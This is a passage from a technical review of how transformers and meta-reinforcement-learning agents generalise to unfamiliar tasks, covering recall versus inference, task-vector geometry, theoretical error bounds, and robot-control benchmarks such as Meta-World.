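The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in eight dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which is exponential. A smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, so greater capacity can make a model keep relying on recall at larger numbers of training tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate.

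Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the competition between recall and inference as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Recall predicts the training tasks better, but it must store every task, whereas the rule for inference stays the same size however many tasks there are. Their model, which assumes that networks favour simple solutions and that loss falls as a power law with more data, predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in regression, classification and estimating the mix of balls in an urn.

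This account also explains why a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks may first learn to infer new tasks and then lose that ability as training continues. The accuracy gained from recall eventually outweighs the disadvantage of having to store the list of tasks. The time this takes grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, so a network above the threshold might infer new tasks only because its training ended before it reverted to recall. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training time of their small transformer and saw no such reversal, which is evidence against this possibility but does not rule it out.

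Real networks do not always match either formula. The errors Gagnon and colleagues found in ambiguous contexts occurred at all four transformer sizes they tried, and extra training on short sequences did not help.

### Covering the space of tasks

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls success on such tasks out-of-distribution generalisation because the new vector was not on the training list. In the terms used earlier, though, these are held-out tasks from the same distribution. Results on them don't show how a model performs in a region that contained no training tasks.

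*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) controlled where the training tasks lay as well as their number. Each task was a weight vector of length 1, and so a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Training tasks came only from a cap of the sphere, the set of points within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole. The cap is half the sphere when $\phi$ is 90° and the whole sphere when $\phi$ is 180°.

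With caps narrower than about 120°, transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. Adding noise of variance 0.25 raised this threshold to about 135°.

With a 120° cap, tasks within 5° of the opposite pole are at least 55° from any training task. Choosing the nearest training task would give a squared error between 0.85 and 1, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. An ideal Bayesian learner with the cap as its prior could do no better than choosing that nearest task, just as a uniform prior between −2 and 2 can never yield a slope above 2. The transformers generalised because they had not learned their training distribution exactly. Specialising did help the narrow-cap transformers, which beat least squares on familiar tasks when examples were few.

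Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers with between 4 and 2,048 tasks and caps of 15° to 180°, and found three regimes:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | poor | poor |
| Many, in a narrow cap | good | poor |
| Many, in a wide cap | good | good |

More tasks from a narrow cap therefore did not make up for the missing region. The threshold stayed at about 120° with two, three or ten layers and with different numbers of dimensions. It was about 135° for a classification problem, and 60° or 135° when each task was a small neural network, depending on how the network's weights were drawn. The 120° figure is unlikely to apply to other kinds of task.

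A new task can also fall outside the training range in scale. With caps of at least 45°, the transformers generalised perfectly to weight vectors shorter than 1, but Goddard and colleagues do not report the same for longer ones. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise finds that a 12-layer transformer was brittle when the hidden weights had a different scale from those in training. Gradient descent, a general method for the same problem, was much more robust.

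Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove when generalisation is possible for a much simpler model, a single layer of attention without the usual softmax. Their theorems assume the following:

- The inputs are independent standard normal vectors.
- The training weight vectors come equally often from two or more normal distributions, each in its own subspace. These subspaces have equal dimension and are at right angles to one another.
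- The model has reached its optimal weights, and prompts are infinitely long in both training and testing.

The error on any new task within the combined span of the subspaces is then $\sigma^2$, the error due to noise alone. If the test tasks come from a subspace tilted out of this span by an angle $\theta$, the error is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the dimension of the span. For example, suppose that some training vectors lie along the first axis and the rest along the second. The model can then handle $(1,1,0)$, a recombination it never saw, but it treats $(0,0,1)$ as if it were zero. A GPT-2-style transformer behaved similarly in their experiments.

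The positive half of this result is largely due to the architecture. For given inputs, the model's prediction is a linear function of the example outputs, so it cannot choose among remembered tasks. Even if it were trained only on slopes 0 and 1, it could estimate a slope of 1.33 from a long enough prompt. A full transformer can learn to recall tasks, which is why the number of training tasks matters for it.

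Kwon and colleagues suggest that the span of the training vectors explains why in-context learning appears to generalise out of distribution. It would explain the failures that Goddard and colleagues mention from other work, in which the test vectors were orthogonal to all the training vectors. But it cannot explain Goddard and colleagues' own 120° threshold, because even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions and so spans the whole space.

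### Task vectors for familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for recall and inference inside small transformers. They generated each training sequence by drawing a hidden task from a finite set, then sampling the whole sequence from that task's distribution. A task was a loaded die, a chain in which the next symbol depends on the current one, or a linear regression in six dimensions.

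They define the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average hidden state on task $k$ after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. For familiar tasks, they propose that the hidden state at position $t$ is approximately

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t},\qquad \beta_{t,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\beta_{t,k}=1,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token. If the network performs Bayesian recall, each weight $\beta_{t,k}$ should equal the posterior probability of task $k$.

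With three training tasks, the task vectors formed a triangle. In the middle layers, the hidden state moved towards the correct task's corner as the context grew, and its weights on the three corners closely tracked the exact posterior over tasks. Moving the state to another point in the triangle changed the predictions to roughly the corresponding mixture of tasks, so the network was using the state's position to predict.

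If the trained slopes were 0 and 1, their task vectors would be the two ends of a line segment. The examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ would give weights of 0.004 and 0.996, so the state would lie almost at the end for slope 1. A slope of 1.33 would need weights of −0.33 and 1.33, which the formula does not allow.

Yan and colleagues prove that hidden states of this form are sufficient for Bayesian recall, in that two more transformer blocks, without the usual layer normalisation, can approximate the Bayesian prediction as closely as desired. The proof shows that such blocks exist, but not that training finds them. It assumes that the weights equal the posterior exactly, that a linear map can remove $\mu_t$ without changing the task and token vectors, that these vectors are all linearly independent, and that every possible next token has at least some minimum probability. Linear independence limits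 the number of tasks, since a 128-dimensional state with six token vectors has room for at most 122 task vectors.

To study new tasks, Yan and colleagues gave three major tasks 90% of the training data and divided the other 10% among up to 1,024 minor tasks. The transformers relied on recall when there were few minor tasks. When there were many, their predictions came closer to general inference, and the hidden states for new tasks moved almost at right angles to the plane of the triangle formed by the major tasks. The directions of this movement encoded statistics of the context. Such statistics can specify any task in the family, just as sums such as 8 and 5 can specify any slope, whereas weights on a list of tasks can specify only mixtures of those tasks.

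The researchers then suppressed each group of directions in turn. The table shows how much of the benefit of context disappeared. A figure above 100% means the predictions became worse than they would be without any context.

| Tasks | Major-task plane suppressed: major tasks | Major-task plane suppressed: new tasks | Second group suppressed: major tasks | Second group suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
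| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions outside the plane reduced performance by at most 3% on average. One network can therefore use largely separate directions to recall its common tasks and to infer unfamiliar ones.

A second theorem gives a reason for the state to leave the plane. It assumes that, after a long context, the hidden state depends only on the task and the current token. It also assumes that predictions near some new task are accurate to within $\delta$ and change at most $L$ times as fast as the state, which must stay bounded. Somewhere near that task, the state's distance from the trained-task subspace is then at least

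$$\frac{c-\delta}{L}-\frac{C}{2^{d_0/k}-1},$$

where $k$ is the dimension of that subspace, $d_0$ is the number of independent ways in which the predictions can vary, and $c$ and $C$ are constants. The intuition is that a six-sided die has five free probabilities, while three remembered dice span only a two-dimensional plane. But with $d_0=5$ and $k=2$, the second term is still about $C/4.7$, so the bound may be too weak to require any distance at all in these experiments. It also does not imply that the new directions must be at right angles to the old ones. That part of the evidence is experimental.

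Yan and colleagues also examined why more tasks favour inference. Adding minor tasks left less data for each one. When they kept the data per minor task fixed, the shift to inference disappeared over the range they could test, whereas widening the network only delayed it. Raventós and colleagues found that more data per task favours inference above the threshold, but 1,024 minor tasks is far below it, and there both teams found that extra data favours recall.

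Recall and inference also emerged in a different order during training than in the work of Wurgaft and colleagues. Here recall came first, probably because three tasks that supply 90% of the data are quick to memorise.

Some tasks cannot be summarised compactly in a task vector. When the hidden task was a balanced string of brackets scattered among random symbols, the network stored the entire sequence of brackets so far. The full sequence left about 3% of the variation in the network's hidden states unexplained, compared with 58–84% for the number of brackets still open.

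### Guarantees for unfamiliar instructions and composed tasks

Theories of in-context learning often assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) points this out and derives an error bound for the case where the two distributions differ. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, distinguish two ways of leaving the training distribution. Either the instruction never accompanied the task in training, or the task itself is new.

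Their first theorem covers familiar tasks with familiar instructions. It assumes a finite set of tasks that all had positive probability in training, and examples that are independent once the task is fixed. Any two tasks must also produce different distributions of examples, with a log-likelihood ratio whose average is finite. With enough examples, $N$, the model's error is then almost surely at most

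$$\beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon_M,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $\varepsilon_M$ measures how far the real model is from the ideal Bayesian one.

The second theorem concerns an unfamiliar instruction, such as "revert" used to mean "reply" when the training data paired it only with undoing changes. Under Bayes' rule, an instruction with zero probability under the correct task would rule that task out, however many examples followed. Tong and colleagues therefore assume that the log-likelihood ratio extends smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one and stays finite. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which makes the correct task unlikely rather than impossible. If the prompt uses a single instruction throughout, its effect is fixed and the evidence from the examples eventually outweighs it. The bound for the real model has a further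 error term, which may not shrink as examples accumulate.

In the slope family with trained slopes 0 and 1, suppose an instruction favours slope 0 by 1,000 to 1. Each noiseless example $(1,1)$ favours slope 1 by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, so 14 examples outweigh the instruction. If every example came with its own instruction favouring slope 0 by a factor of more than $e^{0.5}$, no number of examples would be enough.

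Examples cannot help with a task that had zero probability in training, because its posterior probability stays at zero. Tong and colleagues consider the case where someone supplies a plan that divides the task into familiar steps. A model trained only on slopes 2 and 3 can apply slope 6 by applying 2 and then 3. If the first output is off by 0.1, the second step triples that error to 0.3 and adds its own. Their bound accumulates errors across the plan in this way, so one unreliable step can ruin the result. The bound does not cover finding the plan, which is often the hard part of an unfamiliar task.

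### From small transformers to large language models

In these experiments, the researchers know every training task and can measure how far a new one is from them, which nobody can do for the text that trains a large language model. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks or measure their diversity, so their threshold cannot be converted into an amount of text. The threshold also rose with capacity in their smaller transformers, so extrapolating it to models thousands of times larger is risky.

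The idea that task information occupies few dimensions carries over more easily. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every task's weight vector lies in an $r$-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. Its main theorem covers ridge regression, not a trained transformer. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs whose components inside and outside the subspace are uncorrelated, noiseless outputs, weights drawn from a normal distribution within the subspace, a number of examples $M$ that is large enough relative to $r$, and a ridge penalty that shrinks as $1/M$. With high probability, the error in estimating the task within the subspace is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{r+\log(a/\delta)}/M$, where $a$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. This bound does not depend on the size of the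 larger space, although a separate error term depends on how much the inputs vary outside the subspace.

Tang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3-8B with prompts about factual relations. They corrupted the examples so they no longer showed a consistent relation, then replaced part of the hidden state with values from an intact prompt. Copying 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and copying all the others restored none. But the model had probably learned these relations in training, so the result fits recall as well as it fits inference.

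Yan and colleagues included unnatural tasks when they examined 12 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took familiar word tasks, such as translation, and altered the input word or the answer in an unusual way. Hidden states for the familiar tasks moved towards the matching task vectors, while those for the altered tasks stayed nearly at right angles to them. The small transformers showed a similar pattern, but the evidence from the language models is much weaker because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The same pattern could therefore appear if a model had failed to infer the altered task. The researchers suppressed the relevant directions in the small transformers to rule this out, but not in the language models.

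In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a structure they could not have memorised. They assigned common words at random to the cells of a grid and showed each model a random walk through it, one word per step. The hidden states of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models came to reflect the grid's layout. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as "give the word two cells below", and had to apply it to another word. On a 4 by 4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time, whereas some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in using the inferred layout rather than learning the rule.

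Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given the coordinates, the Gemini models were almost always right. These models date from 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can work out the unstated rules of ARC-AGI-3's environments, may well do better.

Some evidence also suggests that the source of training data affects how widely in-context learning transfers. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) compares a model trained through self-play with models trained on fixed synthetic distributions. Self-play improved performance on all six in-context tasks, which included reversing strings and simulating a stack. Training on sequences from a fixed random grammar worked well for recalling paired items but transferred only weakly to the other five tasks. Self-play may have helped by producing more varied tasks,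 but the comparison does not separate variety from other differences between the training methods.

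## Held-out tasks in control and robotics

A test task for a robot may have a new value of a familiar parameter, such as a target speed, combine familiar parts in a new way, or be a different kind of task. Experiments usually report only the agent's return or success rate, which depends on both how well it infers the task and how well it carries it out. Researchers could help separate the two by giving the policy the true parameters, or by searching for a better embedding $z$ with the policy frozen. They could also train a specialist directly on the new task, since its return shows roughly how much any agent can achieve.

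### New tasks from the training distribution

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL in 2019 on six families of simulated walking and running tasks. Three families varied the target speed of a half-cheetah, the direction of a humanoid, and the goal position of a four-legged robot, and each had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks from the same distribution. A fourth had 40 training and 10 test versions of a two-legged walker that differed in their physical parameters. The last two families consisted only of running forwards and backwards, so the agent had already trained on every task in the test.

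The context was two episodes, or 400 transitions. The baselines were RL², a recurrent policy without a separate task encoder, and MAML and ProMP, which adapt the policy's weights by gradient descent. Averaged over three seeds (training runs with different random numbers), PEARL's final return was 50–100% higher than the baselines' in five of the six families. The test was mild, though, because a new speed drawn from the same distribution as the 100 training speeds has only about a 2% chance of falling outside their range.

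More recent agents learn from fewer tasks. Nakhaei and colleagues used 20 training tasks and 10 held-out tasks in each of nine families, with six seeds. Their agent learned from 1,000 stored episodes per task, which specialist agents had collected at skill levels from random to near-expert. The encoder trained on contexts of 64 transitions. With three episodes of experience on a new task, the agent's average return was 764 on half-cheetah speed tasks and 967 on tasks where a robot finger spins an object at a target speed. The best of the earlier encoders they tested (FOCAL, CSRO and two versions of UNICORN) reached 586 and 632. On a hopping robot with a new mass, the difference was much smaller, 591 against 573.

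The hopper is probably a poor test of task inference, because similar behaviour works for every mass. Nakhaei and colleagues also tested DreamerV3, an agent that learns a recurrent model of its environment and has no separate task encoder. In the first episode on a new task, averaged over three seeds, it scored 555 on the hopper, close to their own agent's 580. On the half-cheetah speed tasks, which each need different behaviour, it scored 179 and their agent scored 664. Some of that gap may come from DreamerV3's policy exploiting errors in a model trained only on stored data, but the difference between the two robots suggests task information matters much more for the half-cheetah.

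Agents that interact with their training tasks have also improved. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) limited training on the half-cheetah speed problem and ran five seeds. Their agent performed well from the first episode at a new speed and remained stable afterwards, whereas PEARL must act on a guess drawn from the prior in its first episode.

Neither Rakelly and colleagues nor Nakhaei and colleagues gave the policy the true speed or mass, so a low return does not show whether the agent inferred the task wrongly or performed it badly.

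### Between and beyond the trained values

Nakhaei and colleagues also tested ten tasks per family with parameter values outside the training ranges. In three families, those ranges had gaps. For example, the half-cheetah trained at speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2 and 6 to 10, where negative numbers mean running backwards. The test speeds were between 2 and 6 in either direction, so the test required interpolation.

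In three other families, the test tasks used both speeds and body lengths outside the training range. The half-cheetah, for example, trained at speeds of 3 to 8 with torso lengths of 0.4 to 0.6. The test speeds were 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the test lengths were 0.3, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.7.

The table gives average returns over six seeds. The agent starts each new task with $z=0$ and updates $z$ at every step. "Familiar" refers to held-out tasks within the training ranges.

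| Problem | Familiar, first episode | New, first episode | Familiar, with three episodes | New, with three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah speed, in the gaps | 706 | 756 | 764 | 968 |
| Finger speed, in the gaps | 943 | 948 | 967 | 979 |
| Walker speed, in the gaps | 786 | 773 | 836 | 833 |
| Half-cheetah length and speed, beyond the range | 935 | 866 | 945 | 861 |
| Finger length and speed, beyond the range | 972 | 887 | 968 | 851 |
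| Walker length and speed, beyond the range | 937 | 788 | 935 | 792 |

The gaps hardly reduced performance. On the half-cheetah, the agent did much better at the new speeds, probably because they exclude the range from 6 to 10, where running is hardest. FOCAL also did better in the gaps, scoring 608 there and 447 at familiar speeds during the first episode. The two sets of tasks therefore differ in difficulty as well as novelty, and measuring the effect of novelty alone would require returns from specialists.

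Beyond the trained range, first-episode returns fell by 7% to 16%. More experience did not reduce these losses, although it raised the half-cheetah's return in the gaps from 756 to 968. Too little experience is therefore unlikely to explain the losses beyond the range. The encoder might return the wrong $z$ however much context it has, or the policy might be unable to use the right one. Some of the tasks may also be harder for any agent, since a robot with an unusually long torso may not be able to run at a speed of 10.

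The encoder could contribute to the problem because it limits each of the ten numbers in $z$ to between −1 and 1, like the bounded encoder that could not represent a slope of 5. Removing the limit reduced the four-legged robot's return from 863 to 453, so the limit helps on familiar tasks. Fitting $z$ directly on the new tasks, without the encoder, would show whether the limit hurts performance on them.

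When Nakhaei and colleagues trained the encoder with only a contrastive loss, the half-cheetah's return in the gaps in the training range was 755 with three episodes of experience. Adding a loss that predicts several steps ahead raised it to 968. Beyond the trained lengths and speeds, the return barely changed (865 and 861). This suggests that inference was limiting performance in the gaps but not beyond the range. However, each policy trained with its own encoder's embeddings, so the policies differed as well as the inferred $z$.

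The remaining families gave mixed results. First-episode return on the hopper rose slightly, from 566 to 583, when the mass went beyond the trained range. On a walker with unfamiliar friction, first-episode return fell from 578 to 474.

The largest fall, from 756 to 411, was for the four-legged robot running in a given direction. Nakhaei and colleagues count this as extrapolation, but their published ranges don't support that. Training covered angles from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, which is the whole circle. The new angles were between $\pi$ and $1.5\pi$ or between $-1.5\pi$ and $-\pi$, so they repeat directions already covered in training, unless the software treats the angles in some way that the ranges don't show. For example, $1.25\pi$ is the same direction as $-0.75\pi$. The new directions all lie in the same half of the circle, and the score may have fallen because the robot ran worse in that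 half.

The prediction errors described earlier don't show what caused any of these losses, because they were measured on the transitions used for training. A corresponding test of control would measure the policy's return on a new task when it is given the correct embedding.

### Training on imagined tasks

If a policy fails because it has never received a certain kind of $z$, one remedy is to invent tasks during training. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021) does this by mixing beliefs about real tasks:

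1. Several copies of the agent, called workers, each practise a different training task. They share one policy and one latent dynamics network, which infers beliefs about the task and has a decoder that predicts rewards.
2. The method combines the workers' beliefs into a mixed belief that may not match any training task.
3. An extra worker acts on the mixed belief, and the decoder supplies the rewards that the imaginary task would give.
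4. Those imaginary rewards train the shared policy. The real rewards from the ordinary workers train both the policy and the latent dynamics network.

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) also builds virtual tasks from the latent vectors of training tasks, but its decoder generates whole contexts. A discriminator, a network that compares generated samples with real ones, should make the generated experience more realistic.

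Suppose the training tasks in the slope family have slopes 0 and 2, and $z$ equals the slope. Mixing them equally gives $z=1$. The decoder computes $zx$, so it predicts 3 at $x=3$, and the policy learns to handle a slope that neither training task has. If negative mixing weights were allowed, weights of 1.5 on slope 2 and −0.5 on slope 0 would give $z=3$. The correct output at $x=3$ would then be 9, but a decoder that treats every $z$ above 2 as 2 would predict 6, and the policy would learn the wrong behaviour for $z=3$. Imagined tasks can therefore extend a policy's abilities only where the decoder's predictions are correct.

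Given an equal mix of the beliefs for two goals, a decoder might predict a single goal midway between them, or it might predict half a reward at each original goal. Only the first is an intermediate task. The second would train the agent to handle uncertainty about two familiar goals, which is useful but different from training it to reach a new one.

Even a perfect policy would need the encoder to infer the right $z$. On a real task with slope 3, the encoder must return 3 from that task's data, and imaginary rewards that train only the policy do not train the encoder to do this. Generated contexts could help, because an encoder can learn from them as it does from real experience.

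A good imagined task serves as another training task for the policy, so the method widens the training distribution without requiring anyone to build more environments. The policy can then treat a new task inside the wider distribution as interpolation. It still cannot handle a task that depends on something absent from every training task, such as a second goal that cancels the first, unless the decoder happens to predict that task's rewards correctly.

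An experiment could test this account by comparing an agent trained on imagined tasks with one trained on real tasks covering the same wider region. If both did well inside that region and failed equally outside it, the imagined tasks would have replaced real training data without otherwise improving generalisation. If the agent trained on imagined tasks did better outside the region, the mixing itself would have helped it generalise further.

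### New pairings of familiar parts

Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, extended the model of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris to tasks that differ in their rewards as well as their physics. Their main test used a four-legged robot that had to discover which of its legs was disabled and which direction earned a reward. Seven directions and four legs made 28 pairings. Training used 12 of them, chosen to include every direction and every leg, and testing used five of the others.

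The agent uses one set of networks to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. With these it simulates many sequences of actions, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. When the agent is tested on a new task, the networks stay frozen and an optimiser fits $z$ to the transitions observed so far, with a penalty that keeps $z$ near a normal prior. The optimiser runs 100 updates after every ten steps.

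Perez and colleagues compared two arrangements of $z$. In the joint version, the networks that predict state and those that predict reward all receive the same vector of eight numbers. In the structured version, four numbers describe the physics and go only to the state predictor, and the other four describe the goal and go only to the reward predictor. With three independent factors of ten values each, a structured model would need to learn roughly 30 values, although there are 1,000 combinations.

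They ran five seeds and used two versions of PEARL as baselines, one trained on the same tasks as their agent and the other on 40 of the 100 possible tasks. Both arrangements of $z$ outperformed both versions of PEARL on the new pairings, although PEARL had up to 15 times as much training data. Both arrangements already did well in the first episode, which PEARL was not designed to do. The structured arrangement did no better than the joint one, perhaps because two factors are too few for the difference to matter.

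Planning may explain much of this advantage. A policy like PEARL's has to produce suitable actions for "left front leg disabled, run north" without having practised that pairing. A planner can take the effects of the disabled leg from one model and the reward for running north from the other, then work out the actions when it needs them. It still needs accurate predictions for the states it reaches.

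Perez and colleagues also tested an eighth direction, which no training task had used. The eight directions are evenly spaced around a circle, so the new one lies 45° from a trained direction on either side. This is interpolation across a wide gap by the definitions used here, though Perez and colleagues call it strong generalisation and describe it as extrapolation. The structured version did best on this test. PEARL did slightly better with fewer training tasks than with 40, which Perez and colleagues attribute to a bias against tasks outside the training distribution.

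Their agent's success on the new pairings shows that the frozen models could support the right behaviour once the optimiser had found $z$. PEARL's lower scores are harder to interpret, because no one gave its policy a correct $z$ for the new pairings.

Perez and colleagues isolated inference in a smaller experiment by giving an agent the correct equations for a pole on a cart, but not the strength of the controls, the pole's length or the goal position. Because the model was correct, any error would have come from inference or planning. After 200 random steps, the fitted values were accurate. When the researchers moved the goal in the fourth episode, only the latent variable for the goal changed. But the experiment used only two tasks, and learned models are rarely so accurate.

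The same question arises on a larger scale with robot models trained on demonstrations. In *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They fine-tuned two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on simulated assembly tasks with 17 objects and four basic skills, or primitives (pick, insert, remove and place). They trained one version of each model on demonstrations of whole tasks and another on the same demonstrations cut into single primitives, each with its own instruction.

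Training left out six combinations of objects and actions. For example, in training the robot only removed or placed a USB connector, while in the test it had to pick it up and insert it. The models received up to ten demonstrations of the new task as context, with no change to their weights. The researchers reduced each demonstration to the average visual features of four frames and put these before the instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds. These results are provisional, because two figure captions in the paper describe its numbers as "illustrative pending verification".

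| Demonstrations | OpenVLA, whole tasks | OpenVLA, primitives | π0.5, whole tasks | π0.5, primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 31 |
| 3 | 34 | 62 | 31 | 66 |
| 10 | 61 | 78 | 58 | 81 |

If these results are reliable, most of the failures without demonstrations were failures to infer the task, because the same weights succeeded much more often with more context. With ten demonstrations, the models trained on primitives did about as well as models fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of the new task, which reached 79% and 82%.

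Success also depended on how much of the task was new. With three demonstrations, OpenVLA trained on primitives succeeded 86% of the time when one pairing of object and primitive was missing from training, but only 42% of the time when three were missing. The success rate of the version trained on whole tasks fell from 51% to 18%.

A separate test required rotating a threaded fastener until it engaged, a primitive absent from training. With five demonstrations, OpenVLA succeeded 8% of the time after training on primitives and 14% after training on whole tasks. Both versions did badly, though the gap of six percentage points is somewhat larger than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of three and four points). Singh and colleagues suggest that the version trained on primitives treats the rotation as the nearest primitive from its training. They did not search for a context vector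 that could produce the rotation, so it is unclear whether the model failed to infer the task or to execute it.

### Different kinds of task

Researchers can study unfamiliar tasks of this kind systematically with Meta-World, the benchmark that Soufi Enavati and colleagues used to test CRAFT. Its robot-arm tasks include pressing buttons, opening doors and fitting objects together. In the easiest test, ML1, the agent trains on one task, and only the positions of objects and goals change.

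Nakhaei and colleagues ran ML1 on all 50 tasks, with 40 training positions and 10 new positions per task. With three episodes of experience, their agent's success rate averaged about 54%, ranging from 0% on four tasks to 100% on nine. Some of the 0% results are weak evidence about generalisation, because the stored data for those tasks contained no successful episodes. The agent succeeded only 7% of the time at reaching for a point. Reaching is a simple movement, so failure to infer the point's position is a plausible cause. Running the same policy with the true position supplied would test this.

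ML10 and ML45 are harder. The agent trains on 10 or 45 of the tasks, then faces five others. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) notes that ML10's test tasks are related to the training tasks but require new operations, such as opening a drawer after learning only to close one. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) cites ML45's difficulty as the reason for evaluating agents on its 45 training tasks instead of the five test tasks.

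Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that researchers had been using two incompatible sets of rewards, because someone had replaced the original set without documenting the change. For picking up and placing an object, the original reward reaches about 1,200 per step on success, while the later one never exceeds 10. PaCo, a multi-task method, had a published success rate of 85% on a set of ten tasks, but when McLean and colleagues ran it, it scored 74% with the later rewards and 26% with the original ones.

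Their revised benchmark offers both sets of rewards under explicit version numbers and adds new sets of 25 tasks. For ML10 and ML45, they allow ten episodes of adaptation and then run three test episodes for each goal position, with ten seeds. They found no statistically significant difference between MAML with either set of rewards and RL² with the later set, so the choice of rewards seems to matter less for some meta-learning methods.

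Nakhaei and colleagues report success rates on both training and test tasks, which shows how much performance drops on unseen tasks. The table gives these rates in per cent, averaged over six seeds, for agents trained on stored data.

| Encoder | ML10, training tasks | ML10, new tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 43 | 5 | 32 | 3 |
| UNICORN | 43 | 4 | 36 | 18 |
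| Nakhaei and colleagues | 84 | 15 | 59 | 24 |

Their method nearly doubled success on ML10's training tasks, but still failed most of the time on the new ones. Training on 45 tasks (ML45) instead of 10 lowered success on the training tasks and raised it on the new ones. This suggests that training on more varied tasks helps with new ones, although ML10 and ML45 have different test tasks. The averages are also hard to interpret because there are only five test tasks. An agent that always solved one and never solved the others would score 20%, so scores of 15% to 24% could come almost entirely from a single task.

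METTA, an agent that interacts with its training tasks, has done better. In October 2026, Najar and colleagues reported that it succeeded more than half the time on the new tasks in both ML10 and ML45, averaged over five seeds. Their baselines included PEARL, VariBAD, MAML, RL² and three transformer agents.

METTA handles the context at two scales. Within an episode, it has a small memory network whose weights $M$ change after every step. The memory learns to predict one vector computed from the latest experience, $v$, from another, $k$:

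$$M \leftarrow M-\eta\,\nabla_M\,\tfrac12\|f_M(k)-v\|^2.$$

For example, if $f_M(k)=Mk$, with $k=x$, $v=y$, $\eta=0.1$ and $M=0$ at the start, the slope example $(1,2)$ changes $M$ to 0.2 and $(2,3)$ then changes it to 0.72. Each step therefore does a small amount of fitting at test time. At the end of an episode, METTA stores one summary vector. In later episodes, attention retrieves information from these summaries and adds it to the memory's current output to produce the $z$ that the policy receives. The policy's weights stay fixed during the test.

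A success rate above 50% is strong evidence that training on some manipulation tasks can help with others. It is less certain how much of this success depends on inferring the task. The agent could see the goal's coordinates in these tests, so it only had to infer the type of task. Many Meta-World tasks also involve moving the hand to an object and then moving the object to a goal. A policy that did this in every task might solve some new ones without identifying them. Repeating the test with $z$ computed from another task's experience would show how much the policy relies on $z$.

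METTA's $z$ also changes at every step and depends on the current state, unlike a stored task vector. It might encode what to do next rather than which task the agent faces. In that case, the memory would help execute the task, and the agent's success would not show that any single vector could specify the new task. Researchers could check this by fixing $z$ at the end of the adaptation episodes and measuring how often the policy still succeeds.

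## Controlled tests of interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

Inference and execution failures are easier to tell apart in grid puzzles than in robot control, because researchers can generate puzzles from rules of a known form and choose which rules go into training. Deliège and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Vision ARC.

### How Vision ARC solves a puzzle

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) introduced Vision ARC, which treats a puzzle as image translation. It draws the input grid on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas and cuts the canvas into patches. An 18-million-parameter transformer receives these patches, along with the puzzle's embedding as an extra token, and predicts the colour of every output pixel.

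Vision ARC trains offline on the 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public training set, with about 1,000 generated pairs for each. All puzzles share the network, and each has its own stored embedding. Unlike HRM and TRM, Vision ARC does not include the evaluation puzzles at this stage. For a new puzzle, it starts with a random embedding and trains the embedding and the network together on the puzzle's demonstrations and on 50 flipped, rotated and recoloured versions of the puzzle. Each version gets its own embedding because the alteration can change the rule. For example, if objects fall downwards in a puzzle, they fall sideways when it is rotated by 90 degrees.

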